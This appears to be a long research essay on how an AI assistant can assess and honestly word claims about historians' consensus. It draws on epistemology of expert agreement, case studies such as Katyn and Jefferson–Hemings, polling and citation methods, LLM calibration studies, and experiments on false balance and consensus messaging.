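Miller still requires social diversity as a separate condition. He imagines that studies of several kinds all found that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies then turned out to have funded every one. The evidence would look just as varied, but few people would still trust it. According to Miller, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees and thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose. All of Miller's conditions are matters of degree, so they can make a consensus more or less credible but can't guarantee that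 it is true.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes at first relied almost entirely on evidence. In 2007 she defended the consensus on climate change by showing that the theory had five marks of good science. Observations supported it, its predictions succeeded, it survived attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence converged on it, and it explained what it was meant to explain. Most of these marks apply to history too. Successful predictions are rarer in history, but a historian who infers that a treaty had a secret clause is making a kind of prediction, which documents found later in the archives may confirm.

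On this approach, the number of experts who accept a theory adds nothing to the case for it. Miller objects that this ignores useful information, especially for people who can't judge the evidence themselves. By 2019 Oreskes had moved closer to his view. Miller reports that she now also asks whether a community includes people with different values and backgrounds, whether it has given dissenters a proper hearing and whether it can criticise itself. Both now consider the experts as well as the evidence. An assistant can do the same, at least partly, because it can often find out what sources historians used as well as what they concluded.

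### What a headcount is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose eleven judges independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98%. The errors tend to cancel because different judges make them in different cases.

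The same arithmetic can also make a majority less reliable than a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Judges can be wrong this often when a forged document or a popular prejudice makes the wrong answer look better than the right one.

The margin matters too. For someone who starts with no view either way, each vote for a claim from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, and each vote against cancels one vote for. A six-to-five vote therefore makes the claim 60% likely to be true, the same as a single judge's vote. An eight-to-three vote makes it about 88% likely, and an eleven-to-nil vote about 99%. This gives an assistant good reason to distinguish settled claims from majority views instead of just naming the larger side.

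All of these figures assume that the judges are independent. Suppose the eleven judges are historians who all repeat one chronicle, whose author was right 60% of the time. They will be unanimous, but they will be right only 60% of the time. A thousand careful readers of the same chronicle would do no better. If four of the eleven rely on one archive, four on a second and three on a third, and each archive is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 65% of the time, the same as a majority of three independent historians.

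Miller notes that it is unclear when the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* adds that people who debate whether majority opinion counts as evidence have rarely estimated how much dependence weakens it. For history, an assistant can at least check the footnotes for shared sources. Textual scholars draw family trees of manuscripts to find which ones copied a common ancestor, and a similar tree of recent books on a topic would often show that many of them rely on the same two or three archival studies.

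Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, goes further and argues that some people's agreement adds no evidence at all. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it. Goldman holds that a second person's agreement adds support only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A perfect follower is certain to agree in both cases, so their agreement adds none. Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, reaches a similar result by asking what one could have expected beforehand. If twenty people were certain to agree with each other, their shared opinion is only as much evidence as the opinion of one of them.

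Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that real experts are seldom followers of this kind. Someone who repeats a guru without any judgement isn't an expert and shouldn't be counted as one. Real experts normally have reasons for trusting their source and would stop trusting it if they found evidence against it, so their agreement still adds something even though it depends on the source. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady also denies that dependent opinions are always worthless.

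Goldman can accept much of this, because he allows that a person who thinks critically about what someone else says is partly independent. Suppose a historian checks a colleague's footnotes before accepting a claim, and as a result accepts 90% of true claims but only 50% of false ones. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.8, which takes a reader from 50% to about 64%. If a textbook writer copies the claim without checking it, the odds don't change. The value of agreement therefore depends on how much checking historians do, which varies a good deal. A specialist reviewing a book in her own field may go back to the documents, whereas someone writing a survey of world history has to take almost everything on trust.

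Dependence can also help. Miller points out that researchers who divide the work and criticise each other often do better than people working alone, even though their conclusions are no longer independent.

### Jefferson and Hemings

A fair number of biographers denied that Jefferson was the father of Sally Hemings's children, and nobody had coerced them. On Tucker's account, their agreement failed the condition that the group be mixed.

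The biographers were nearly all white, and many admired Jefferson. Two of the most influential, Dumas Malone and Merrill Peterson, held the same chair, one after the other, at the University of Virginia, which Jefferson founded. The chair was named after the foundation that owns Monticello. Hemings's descendants had passed down the story of their ancestry, and *Ebony*, a magazine for Black Americans, published an article about some of them in 1954. But few Black scholars held posts from which they could have challenged the standard biographies.

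Miller's condition about evidence was not met either. In Goldman's terms, a dozen biographers who all believed Jefferson's white grandchildren did not count as a dozen independent witnesses. They also discounted published evidence to the contrary, although Malone had done much to establish when Jefferson was at Monticello.

A sceptical reader could have noticed all this in 1990, but could also have misused Tucker's test by applying it only to the dissenters. Tucker warns against histories that serve a group's self-esteem, and a hostile critic might have dismissed the Hemings family's account on that ground. The warning applied at least as much to the biographers, who had a hero's reputation to protect.

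The consensus that formed after Gordon-Reed's book and the 1998 DNA test does better on both counts, because it draws on genetics, dates and testimony and includes people who had argued the other way. Joseph Ellis, who had judged the relationship unlikely in his biography *American Sphinx*, publicly changed his mind after the DNA results. Some dissent continues. In 2001 a commission of scholars, convened by a society formed to defend Jefferson's reputation, reported that the case was unproven, and most of its members suspected Jefferson's brother Randolph or another relative. An assistant could reasonably write that nearly all historians of the subject now think Jefferson was the father, and mention that the DNA alone can't exclude his male relatives.

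### Katyn

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet security police shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners, several thousand of them in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk. Germany announced in April 1943 that it had found the graves. The Soviet government blamed the Germans, and in January 1944 a Soviet commission reported that German forces had carried out the killings in 1941. That remained the official Soviet account until April 1990, when the Soviet government admitted responsibility. In 1992 Russia released the order of March 1940, signed by Stalin and other Politburo members.

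Here the agreement was coerced. Soviet historians could not publish any other account, and in communist Poland the censors' instructions forbade any attempt to blame the Soviet Union. One of the censors smuggled these instructions to Sweden in 1977. More generally, Tucker notes that Communist accounts of the revolution changed from purge to purge, as one would expect if politics produced the agreement. The other conditions would have been little help, because the Soviet Union had many historians of many nationalities, and their agreement could have passed for that of a large and mixed group.

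Complete agreement should have raised doubts. Miller argues that when people are free to disagree, somebody usually does, even when the evidence is strong, so unanimity suggests that someone may have silenced the dissenters.

Outside the Soviet bloc, most independent investigators concluded from the evidence that the Soviets were guilty. The last letters and diary entries found on the bodies were from the spring of 1940, when the Soviets held the area. But coercion had affected the case against the Soviets too. In 1943 the Germans brought in an international commission of forensic experts, mostly from countries they occupied or were allied with, which concluded that the Soviets were responsible. After the war, its Bulgarian and Czech members withdrew their findings under communist rule. François Naville, from neutral Switzerland, stood by his, and his opinion deserved more weight than theirs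 because neither the Germans nor the Soviets had power over him.

When controls loosened under Mikhail Gorbachev, the historian Natalia Lebedeva and some of her Soviet colleagues found records of the prisoners' transports in Moscow archives. They began publishing their work shortly before the official admission. An assistant that simply counted histories published in Moscow and Warsaw before 1990 would still conclude that the Germans were guilty.

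## Can an assistant find out how many historians hold a view?

"Most historians think Germany bore the largest share of responsibility for the war of 1914" is a claim about historians that anyone could check by asking enough of them, but hardly anyone does. *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?* (Whaples, 1995) noted that people often assert a consensus in the field but are usually guessing, because nobody systematically records what the many silent scholars believe after weighing the arguments. Researchers have tried to find out by polling specialists, sorting publications according to the view they take, and mapping who cites whom.

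### Polling specialists

Whaples wrote to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association who taught in the United States, 90 of them economists and 88 historians. For each of forty propositions about American history, they could agree, agree with provisos, or disagree. About 48% replied, or roughly 46 economists and 39 historians.

| Proposition | Economists who disagreed | Historians who disagreed |
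|---|---|---|
| Just before the Revolution, white Americans had one of the world's highest living standards | 5% | 3% |
| Slavery was economically moribund on the eve of the Civil War | 98% | 95% |
| Delegates' personal economic interests significantly affected their votes at the Constitutional Convention | 30% | 53% |
| Sharecropping held back the South's growth after the Civil War | 52% | 33% |
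| New Deal policies as a whole lengthened and deepened the Great Depression | 51% | 74% |
| After the Civil War, economic competition among whites played an important part in protecting Black southerners from coercion | 34% | 78% |

Whaples saw a consensus against a proposition when at least two-thirds disagreed, and a consensus in favour when no more than a third did. This is much looser than requiring near-unanimity, which would leave only the first two propositions above as settled. He also counted acceptance with provisos as support. About 70% of each group accepted that farmers' protests in the Midwest after 1870 were a reaction to the commercialisation of agriculture, but only 30% of the economists and 38% of the historians accepted it without provisos, and the results don't show what the provisos were.

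In a survey of 39 historians, chance can move a percentage by about 15 points in either direction, and the wording of the question can move it further. Whaples asked whether the financial crisis of the 1830s had causes largely beyond President Jackson's control, as the economist Peter Temin had argued. At least 87% of the economists and of the historians agreed, with or without provisos. But David Whitten got a more divided response when he asked teachers of the subject whether they presented Temin's analysis as the explanation of the collapse of 1837. Among economists, 21 said yes and 20 said no, and among historians, 4 said yes and 12 said no. Whaples suggests that his question was narrower, and that teachers who combined Temin's account with the older one may have ticked "agree with provisos".

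The results of polls of biblical scholars depend heavily on who attends. In 2011 Paul Foster handed out forms at the British New Testament Conference asking which letters Paul wrote. About 109 people returned them, which Foster guessed was 70% of the audience. According to *Authorship of (Pauline) Epistles* (Threads from Henry's Web, 2019), 100 said that Paul did not write the Letter to the Hebrews and nine were uncertain. On Ephesians, 39 thought Paul wrote it, 42 thought he did not, and 28 were undecided.

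In November 2024 Bruce Longenecker and his student Zen Hess polled 153 members of the Society of Biblical Literature at its meeting in San Diego. This time 65% said Paul was significantly or somewhat involved in writing Ephesians, and 29% said he was not. The Sacred Page's *The 2024 Survey of Pauline Scholars* (2024) describes its author's surprise at the result, since he had believed that only a very small minority credited Paul with the letter. He doubts that opinion has shifted and suspects that the pool of respondents explains the result. B. J. Oropeza, in Patheos' *Which Letters of Paul did Paul Really Write?*, points out that most respondents were probably American and that Europeans might be more sceptical, though he also sees a possible trend. The question had also changed, so someone who thinks a colleague drafted the letter from Paul's notes could have answered "no" in 2011 and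 "somewhat involved" in 2024.

Estimates made without a poll vary even more. In his standard introduction to the New Testament, Raymond Brown estimated that about 80% of critical scholars think Paul did not write Ephesians. Joseph Fantin, in a 2011 book that the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2026) quotes, used another scholar's list of commentaries and found a roughly even split that had lasted for decades.

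Scholars are hard to poll even when they agree to take part. Revington (2026), in *Which Books and Scholars Have Been the Most Influential*, asked Canadian biblical scholars about influence in their field. Of the 114 who consented, fewer than half gave usable answers. He also had to decide who counted as Canadian, and included E. P. Sanders, an American who taught in Ontario for 18 years. A poll of historians on 1914 would require a similar decision about whether to include military historians, political scientists and journalists who write history, such as Max Hastings.

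### Sorting publications

Specialists also publish their opinions, so a researcher can count publications instead of people. Naomi Oreskes did this for climate change. She searched a database of scientific journals for the phrase "global climate change" and sorted 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 by their position. None rejected the view that humans were causing recent warming, and about a quarter took no position on it. If even 1% of such papers had rejected it, the chance of finding none among 928 would be below one in ten thousand.

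Miller thinks the method would transfer easily to other cases, but history may be harder. Historians make many of their most important arguments in books, which often have no abstract. The verdict may be in the last chapter or spread over several. Historians also write in many languages that journal databases cover poorly. An assistant could read book reviews instead, since a reviewer usually states the thesis, but reviewers sometimes get it wrong, as Fischer's reviewers did when they accused him of blaming Germany alone.

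The sample would also be smaller. If a quarter of the specialists on a question dissent, ten books chosen at random would still all take the majority view about 6% of the time. The first ten that a search engine returns are not random, and may share a language, a decade or a publisher.

Language models can now do the sorting, which used to take months. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used one to study why some materials superconduct at unusually high temperatures, which physicists have argued over since the 1980s. They collected about 180,000 publications on superconductivity and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine rival explanations. A model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each explanation. About 5,400 papers supported at least one explanation,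 and on average these papers gave some support to nearly two.

The scores stayed much the same when the researchers reworded their instructions, and changed most when they substituted a different model. The balance between the explanations shifted when they gave more weight to heavily cited papers and newer techniques. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, and Cheng and colleagues could compare theirs with what experts in the field already believed, but not with a poll of physicists. Counting papers also gives more weight to people who publish more, which would matter in history too. A historian who wrote nine articles for one side would be counted nine times, and a colleague who read them all and disagreed only in lectures wouldn't be counted at all.

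*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reports a test in which language models judged whether the scientific literature supported or refuted a claim. When the models were given a single abstract chosen by experts, their verdicts matched that of the wider literature only 60.3% of the time. One good article on the July crisis is probably no better a guide to what other historians think.

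### Mapping citations

In 2010 Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to measure agreement in a field without reading its papers. They treated the field as a network of papers linked by citations, and used an algorithm to look for clusters of papers that mostly cite one another. They expected a divided field to contain such clusters, which would disappear as its researchers came to agree.

The basic measure, modularity, is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share that would fall there by chance. Suppose a field has two equal camps and 90% of citations stay within a camp. By chance, 50% would, so modularity is 0.4. If scholars cite both camps equally, modularity is zero.

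Shwed and Bearman assumed that a citation is more likely to show agreement than disagreement. Miller reports that Jeroen Bruggeman and colleagues objected, having found that separating approving citations from critical ones produces different clusters. Separating them requires someone to judge each citation, which brings back the labour and subjectivity that the method was meant to avoid. Shwed and Bearman published a rebuttal. The model that Cheng and colleagues used doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't distinguish between supportive, critical and background citations.

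The objection is especially serious for history. Nearly everyone who writes about 1914 cites Fischer, often to disagree with him, so a map of those citations could suggest that historians agree with him. Language barriers can make agreement look like a dispute. If Polish and Spanish historians reach the same conclusion but seldom read each other, the map will show two separate clusters. Footnotes to archives would add nothing to the map, though they are often the best clue to why two historians differ.

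### When a consensus looks stronger than it is

A joint statement by experts doesn't reliably show how many experts agree. The philosopher John Beatty argues, as Miller reports, that experts may hide their disagreements to protect their reputation and keep the public's trust, as American geneticists did in their 1956 report on radiation. In 1951, French and German historians who met to improve school textbooks agreed in a joint statement that the documents did not show any government or people deliberately seeking a European war in 1914. The statement is good evidence of what the delegates would sign, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed, and in the 1960s Fischer argued the opposite about Germany.

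A poll can also overstate how many people have examined a question. Most of Whaples's respondents rejected the claim that giving away land in the nineteenth century had reduced America's productive capacity. He said that they either didn't accept the argument or hadn't heard of it.

Often the only evidence of a consensus is a phrase such as "most historians" that one writer has copied from another. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, in *Can we trust you when you say most scholars think something*, says that such claims rest on wide knowledge of the field and of the people who teach it. That is a reasonable basis for a claim by someone who has spent decades among those people. The claim is weaker evidence when a website repeats it without naming him. Wikipedia requires editors to cite a source for such claims, but this helps only if the source had grounds for the claim.

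Real figures can lose their context in the same way. *Economists v. Historians on the New Deal and the Great Depression*, a 2009 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, used Whaples's poll to call the view that the New Deal prolonged the Depression "basically mainstream" among economic historians. About half of the economists had agreed, but only 27% without provisos, and the post noted that far fewer historians agreed. A reader who remembered only "mainstream" would overestimate how many historians held the view. Foster's chart of opinion on Paul's letters also spread from one blog to another, so a search may return several pages that all rely on the same 109 forms.

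Scholars often speak of a consensus on seven of the thirteen letters traditionally credited to Paul, but that phrase may be ambiguous. The abstract of Foster's article, which appears in Patheos' *Paul Foster on the Authenticity of 2 Thessalonians*, calls the consensus "crumbling". *Redescribing the Pauline Corpus as a Pseudonymous Collection of the Second Century* (2026) objects in its abstract that scholars rarely question it. Both can be right, because few scholars doubt that Paul wrote at least those seven letters, but many doubt that he wrote only those. In the 2024 poll, majorities thought he was significantly involved in nine.

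Scholars may also agree within their own community but disagree with other communities. Arnold writes in *Who wrote Ephesians?* that few evangelical scholars doubt that Paul wrote the letter, while Ehrman writes that most critical scholars think he didn't. Each claim could be accurate about the group it describes.

In Whaples's poll, about 66% of the economists but only 22% of the historians accepted that competition among whites had helped to protect Black southerners. Combined support is 44% if the two disciplines get equal weight. It is 54% if they are weighted by the association's membership, which included 427 people teaching in economics and business departments and 165 in history departments. Whether "most economic historians accept this" is true therefore depends on the weights, and a reader given either version wouldn't learn that the disciplines disagree.

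National literatures can differ in the same way. Most historians in Ukraine call the famine of 1932–33 a genocide, while specialists elsewhere are divided. An assistant that searched in only one language could miss either the near-consensus in Ukraine or the division elsewhere.

### What models know about expert opinion

Even if nobody has counted the historians who hold a view, an assistant might have absorbed a fair sense of expert opinion from its training text. Climate science provides a test, because the IPCC has graded its confidence in thousands of claims. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest reports, each with a confidence label from "low" to "very high". They removed the labels from 300 sentences and asked models to restore them. GPT-4 was right 47% of the time after seeing four examples, compared with an average of about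 36% for three educated non-experts and about 25% for guessing.

The models consistently overstated confidence in claims that the IPCC had labelled "low" or "medium", where readers most need a warning. They answered "I don't know" in at most 4% of cases, although the instructions had described them as knowledgeable. They did better on the report that came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, which suggests they were partly reproducing labels from their training data.

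The same researchers tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 48.7% accurate, but it reached 89.3% with search. Letting a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason for longer helped at first, then made it less accurate and more overconfident, though accuracy partly recovered at the longest settings. The researchers conclude that access to evidence matters more than extra reasoning. But the IPCC prints its labels right after the sentences, so the model may simply have looked up the answers, which an assistant can't do for most historical claims because they have no printed label.

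Those models are old, and current ones may not share their overconfidence. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of an unsigned text and say how confident they were. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average and right 5% of the time. Naming an author is different from estimating how many historians hold a view, but the result is a reason to test each model separately.

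Whaples's forty propositions could serve as a small test for history, but his results have been in print since 1995, so a model may have been trained on them. Asking assistants to predict the results of a new poll before publication would be fairer.

### Simulated panels of historians

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives developers who lack a poll of historians good reason not to trust a simulated one. In such a simulation, a model might play a dozen historians who argue about July 1914 and then vote.

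Shao used records of people solving a logic puzzle in small groups. They had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about the letters and numbers on them, and the puzzle had one correct answer. For each of 100 groups, Shao created one AI agent per participant, gave it that person's starting answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, which allow the fairest comparison, the people ended up fully agreeing 51.1% of the time. The agents did so 85.2% of the time when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode, and 95.6% when it reasoned at length first.

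Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", without changing the logic, the reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, on the original puzzle, all the reasoning agents in a group gave the same answer 91% of the time even though they could not see each other's messages, so a panel of this kind is more like one respondent answering several times than several respondents.

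A developer can't just subtract the excess agreement. In a much smaller trial, Shao replayed a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, and the agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the people had. The question of who was responsible for a war is more like that one than like a card puzzle, so a simulated panel of historians might exaggerate their disagreement instead.

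### What to say when nobody has counted

Many claims, such as the date of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, need no count, and an assistant can simply state them as facts. Where specialists do differ, the wording should match the evidence the assistant has about them. If a historian who reviewed the debate has described the balance of opinion, the assistant can pass that on with a name and a date:

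> Annika Mombauer, who reviewed the debate in 2015, writes that most historians now think the war was avoidable. I don't know of a poll of historians on the question.

If no review describes the balance, the assistant can name the historians it has found without implying that it has counted the rest:

> Sean McMeekin puts the main responsibility on Russia, and Max Hastings puts it on Germany. I found no survey or review that shows which view is more common among historians today.

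For a topic that few people have studied, the size of the field is part of the answer. In this invented example, the assistant also mentions that the historians are not independent:

> Only three historians seem to have worked on these tax records. All three think the harvest failed, but one of them taught the other two.

Where scholarly communities disagree, the assistant should describe them separately:

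> Most historians in Ukraine call the famine a genocide. Specialists elsewhere are divided, and I know of no poll that covers both groups.

An assistant should not write "about 70% of historians" unless someone has surveyed them, because readers will assume the percentage comes from a count. "Many historians" is safer but conveys little, since in a large field it can be true of both sides. "I found no survey" is more useful if the assistant adds where it looked, for example "in English and German, but not in Serbian or Russian".

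## What readers take from graded wording and two-sided answers

An assistant can describe historians' opinions accurately and still mislead, because readers may interpret "settled" or "most historians" differently than the assistant intended. An assistant that grades its claims assumes readers will understand the grades as defined, and one that states its own confidence assumes they will take 60% as 60%. An assistant that presents two accounts without grading them assumes readers won't conclude that historians are evenly split. Psychologists have tested versions of all these assumptions, mostly on climate change, health and economics, and rarely on history.

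### Words that stand for numbers

Lists that tie words to probabilities, like the IPCC's, go back to Sherman Kent, who taught history at Yale before he became an intelligence analyst. In March 1951 his office at the Central Intelligence Agency called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their estimates ran from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

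A fixed list settles what the writer means, but readers may still understand the words in their own way. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, paid 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, readers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values that would also fit. One group got no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. Few people in either group gave a range that lay wholly inside the official one:

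| Term and official meaning | No definitions | Definitions one click away |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% failed it even though most of that range is correct. But about half of each group placed "very unlikely" entirely above 10%, which is outside the official range. The sentences they read may partly explain this, since one of them stated that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Readers also took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

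Two further groups in the 2009 experiment saw a numerical range printed beside each term, a format Budescu and colleagues recommended as better. They later tested it on about 10,000 people in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the words alone as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also got the numbers, so most people still misread the terms. The numbers helped in all 17 languages tested and made interpretations more alike across languages, which is useful for an assistant that answers in dozens of languages.

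So few users are likely to learn what "settled" means if a developer defines it on a help page. An assistant would do better to put the meaning next to the word, as in "settled, meaning that nearly all specialists accept it". The benefit might be smaller than in the climate experiments, because historians seldom have percentages to report and "nearly all" is vague.

Experts have trouble with these terms too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people who were writing IPCC reports. Of the 346 who opened the survey, between about 200 and 250 answered most of the questions about confidence levels. When "likely" appeared with "high confidence", 50% of the probability ranges they gave fell within the official range, compared with only 18% when it appeared with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were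 42% with "high confidence" and 20% with "medium confidence".

The IPCC keeps likelihood and confidence separate, but its own experts combined them. They gave wider probability ranges, closer to 50%, when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence". Only 12% followed the rule to report just the evidence and agreement ratings, without a confidence level, when both are low. Ordinary readers would probably blend the two ratings similarly if an assistant wrote "a majority view, based on medium evidence". It would be clearer to write "most specialists think so, but they have only two chronicles to go on".

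Social scientists in Kause's survey matched the official ranges less often than earth scientists did, and some objected to the vocabulary. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A historian could similarly object to assigning a likelihood to a Marxist reading of the French Revolution.

Two phrases that express the same probability can also give different impressions of how far experts agree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in all. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". The negative phrase directs attention to reasons why something won't happen. In one task, people tended to complete sentences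 containing negative phrases with reasons such as a house being far from the river, and sentences containing positive phrases with reasons such as the house being close to it.

For historical claims, this suggests stating what specialists accept rather than what they consider unlikely. For example, an assistant could write "Nearly all specialists think Jefferson was the father." It would also be correct to write "It is unlikely that one of Jefferson's nephews was the father," but a reader could take that as a sign that specialists are still arguing.

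No published experiment seems to have tested the words "settled", "majority" and "disputed". If readers also take these words as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, they will misread "settled" the most, because "disputed" is already in the middle. The IPCC's rule that authors may state overwhelming findings as plain fact avoids this problem, because a plain statement such as "Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914" has no label to misread.

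### Two experts side by side

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016), a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether opposing comments distort people's view of expert opinion even when they know exactly how many experts are on each side. He used real votes from a panel of leading American economists on four statements, two on which the panel largely agreed and two on which it was divided. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed.

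Koehler recruited 402 Americans online and analysed the answers of 393. Each saw one statement and the percentages of economists on a panel who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw two comments, one labelled as coming from an economist who agreed and the other from one who disagreed. The comments added no information about how far the panel agreed, because the percentages already covered everyone on it.

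The comments nevertheless made the panel seem less united on the two statements that most of its members accepted. On those statements, people who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on how united the panel seemed on the two statements that divided it. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

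Koehler asked about agreement in several ways, and the distortion was clearest when people rated how much agreement there was. When he asked them how many of another 20 economists would accept the statement, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people used the figures when they had to give a number but relied more on the debate they had just read when they gave a general impression.

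He found a similar pattern in three experiments on film reviews, with almost 800 people in total. They saw how many critics had praised or panned each of ten unnamed films, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. The excerpts made people see slightly less difference between acclaimed films and mediocre ones. In the first experiment, people who read the excerpts gave the acclaimed films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the counts.

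The effect was larger in the third film experiment, where Koehler made participants pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it. He infers that false balance might do more harm in ordinary reading, where quotations stand out more than a remark about the weight of opinion. Assistants' answers would have this problem because the rival accounts take up most of the text and the words "most historians" are easy to miss.

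Readers who infer a real dispute from a two-sided report may be reasoning well. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that on specialised subjects such a report may be the only evidence a lay reader has about what experts think. Someone who knows nothing about the Black Death and reads two paragraphs, one affirming that it happened and one denying it, can reasonably suppose that both views have serious support, so an assistant that presents them this way can't blame the user for drawing that conclusion.

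One possible remedy is to show several comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side. Koehler suggests this, but didn't try it, as a way to test whether two opposing comments lead people to divide experts into two equal groups, which is one explanation of his results. Wikipedia's rule that more prominent views get more space is similar. But a short answer can't fit nine comments on one side and one on the other.

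A plain statement of where most experts stand is shorter than a two-sided answer. In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that when people are reminded of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it".

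This result doesn't necessarily contradict Koehler's finding that readers were misled even when they had the exact figures, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw figures and comments with people who saw only the figures. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could undo the harm of a contrarian argument. A statement might restore people's earlier view of the consensus but still leave it lower than if they had read the statement alone. People also know a good deal about climate change already, whereas few of Koehler's readers would have known what economists think of carbon taxes.

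Other experiments suggest the correction may be incomplete. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that describing how expert opinion divides among competing claims removed some of the added uncertainty. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that falsely balanced coverage lowered people's estimates of the climate consensus, especially among supporters of free markets, who tend to be warier of climate policy.

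These experiments support treating settled and disputed claims differently. If a user asks about a denier's argument, the assistant should explain what is wrong with it and also say plainly that specialists reject it. On a question that divides historians, such as intent in the Soviet famine, two-sided answers seem to do little harm, because Koehler's readers weren't misled when economists were in fact divided. The evidence is thinnest for views that most historians hold but a substantial minority reject. About 90% or about 40% of the panel supported each of Koehler's statements, so his results don't show how readers would respond if three-quarters of historians were on one side.

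### Telling people that experts agree

The most studied statement about expert agreement is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covers 10,527 people recruited online. Before seeing any message, they estimated on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed. One group then read about the 97%, another read the same message with an added figure, and a control group read something else.

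The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed, but it barely changed what they believed themselves. Its effect on perceived agreement was *d* = 0.47, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. For people's own beliefs, *d* was 0.10 (54%) for the belief that humans are the main cause of climate change and 0.06 for the belief that the climate is changing at all. The message had no clear direct effect on support for public action.

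Earlier experiments, including some on vaccines and genetically modified food, had similar results. Tschötschel's *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* describes a 2025 analysis by Jacob Rode and colleagues that pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants. The analysis found that consensus messages slightly increased support for climate action. According to the analysis, this happened because people first learned that scientists agree, then became more convinced and more worried. Seven of the nine studies were American. In Germany the effects were close to zero, probably because most people there already accepted the science.

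*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses the worry that participants simply repeat the number they have just read. It reports that the message still corrected misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% was mere repetition. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than those who gave another figure, though one would expect them to change less if they were only repeating the number.

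Grading expert agreement is meant to tell people what historians think, and the climate message did fairly well at telling people what climate scientists think. A single sentence saying that historians agree will probably do much less to persuade readers that the historians are right. That may not be a bad thing, since people who adopted every consensus they heard about would also adopt the mistaken ones.

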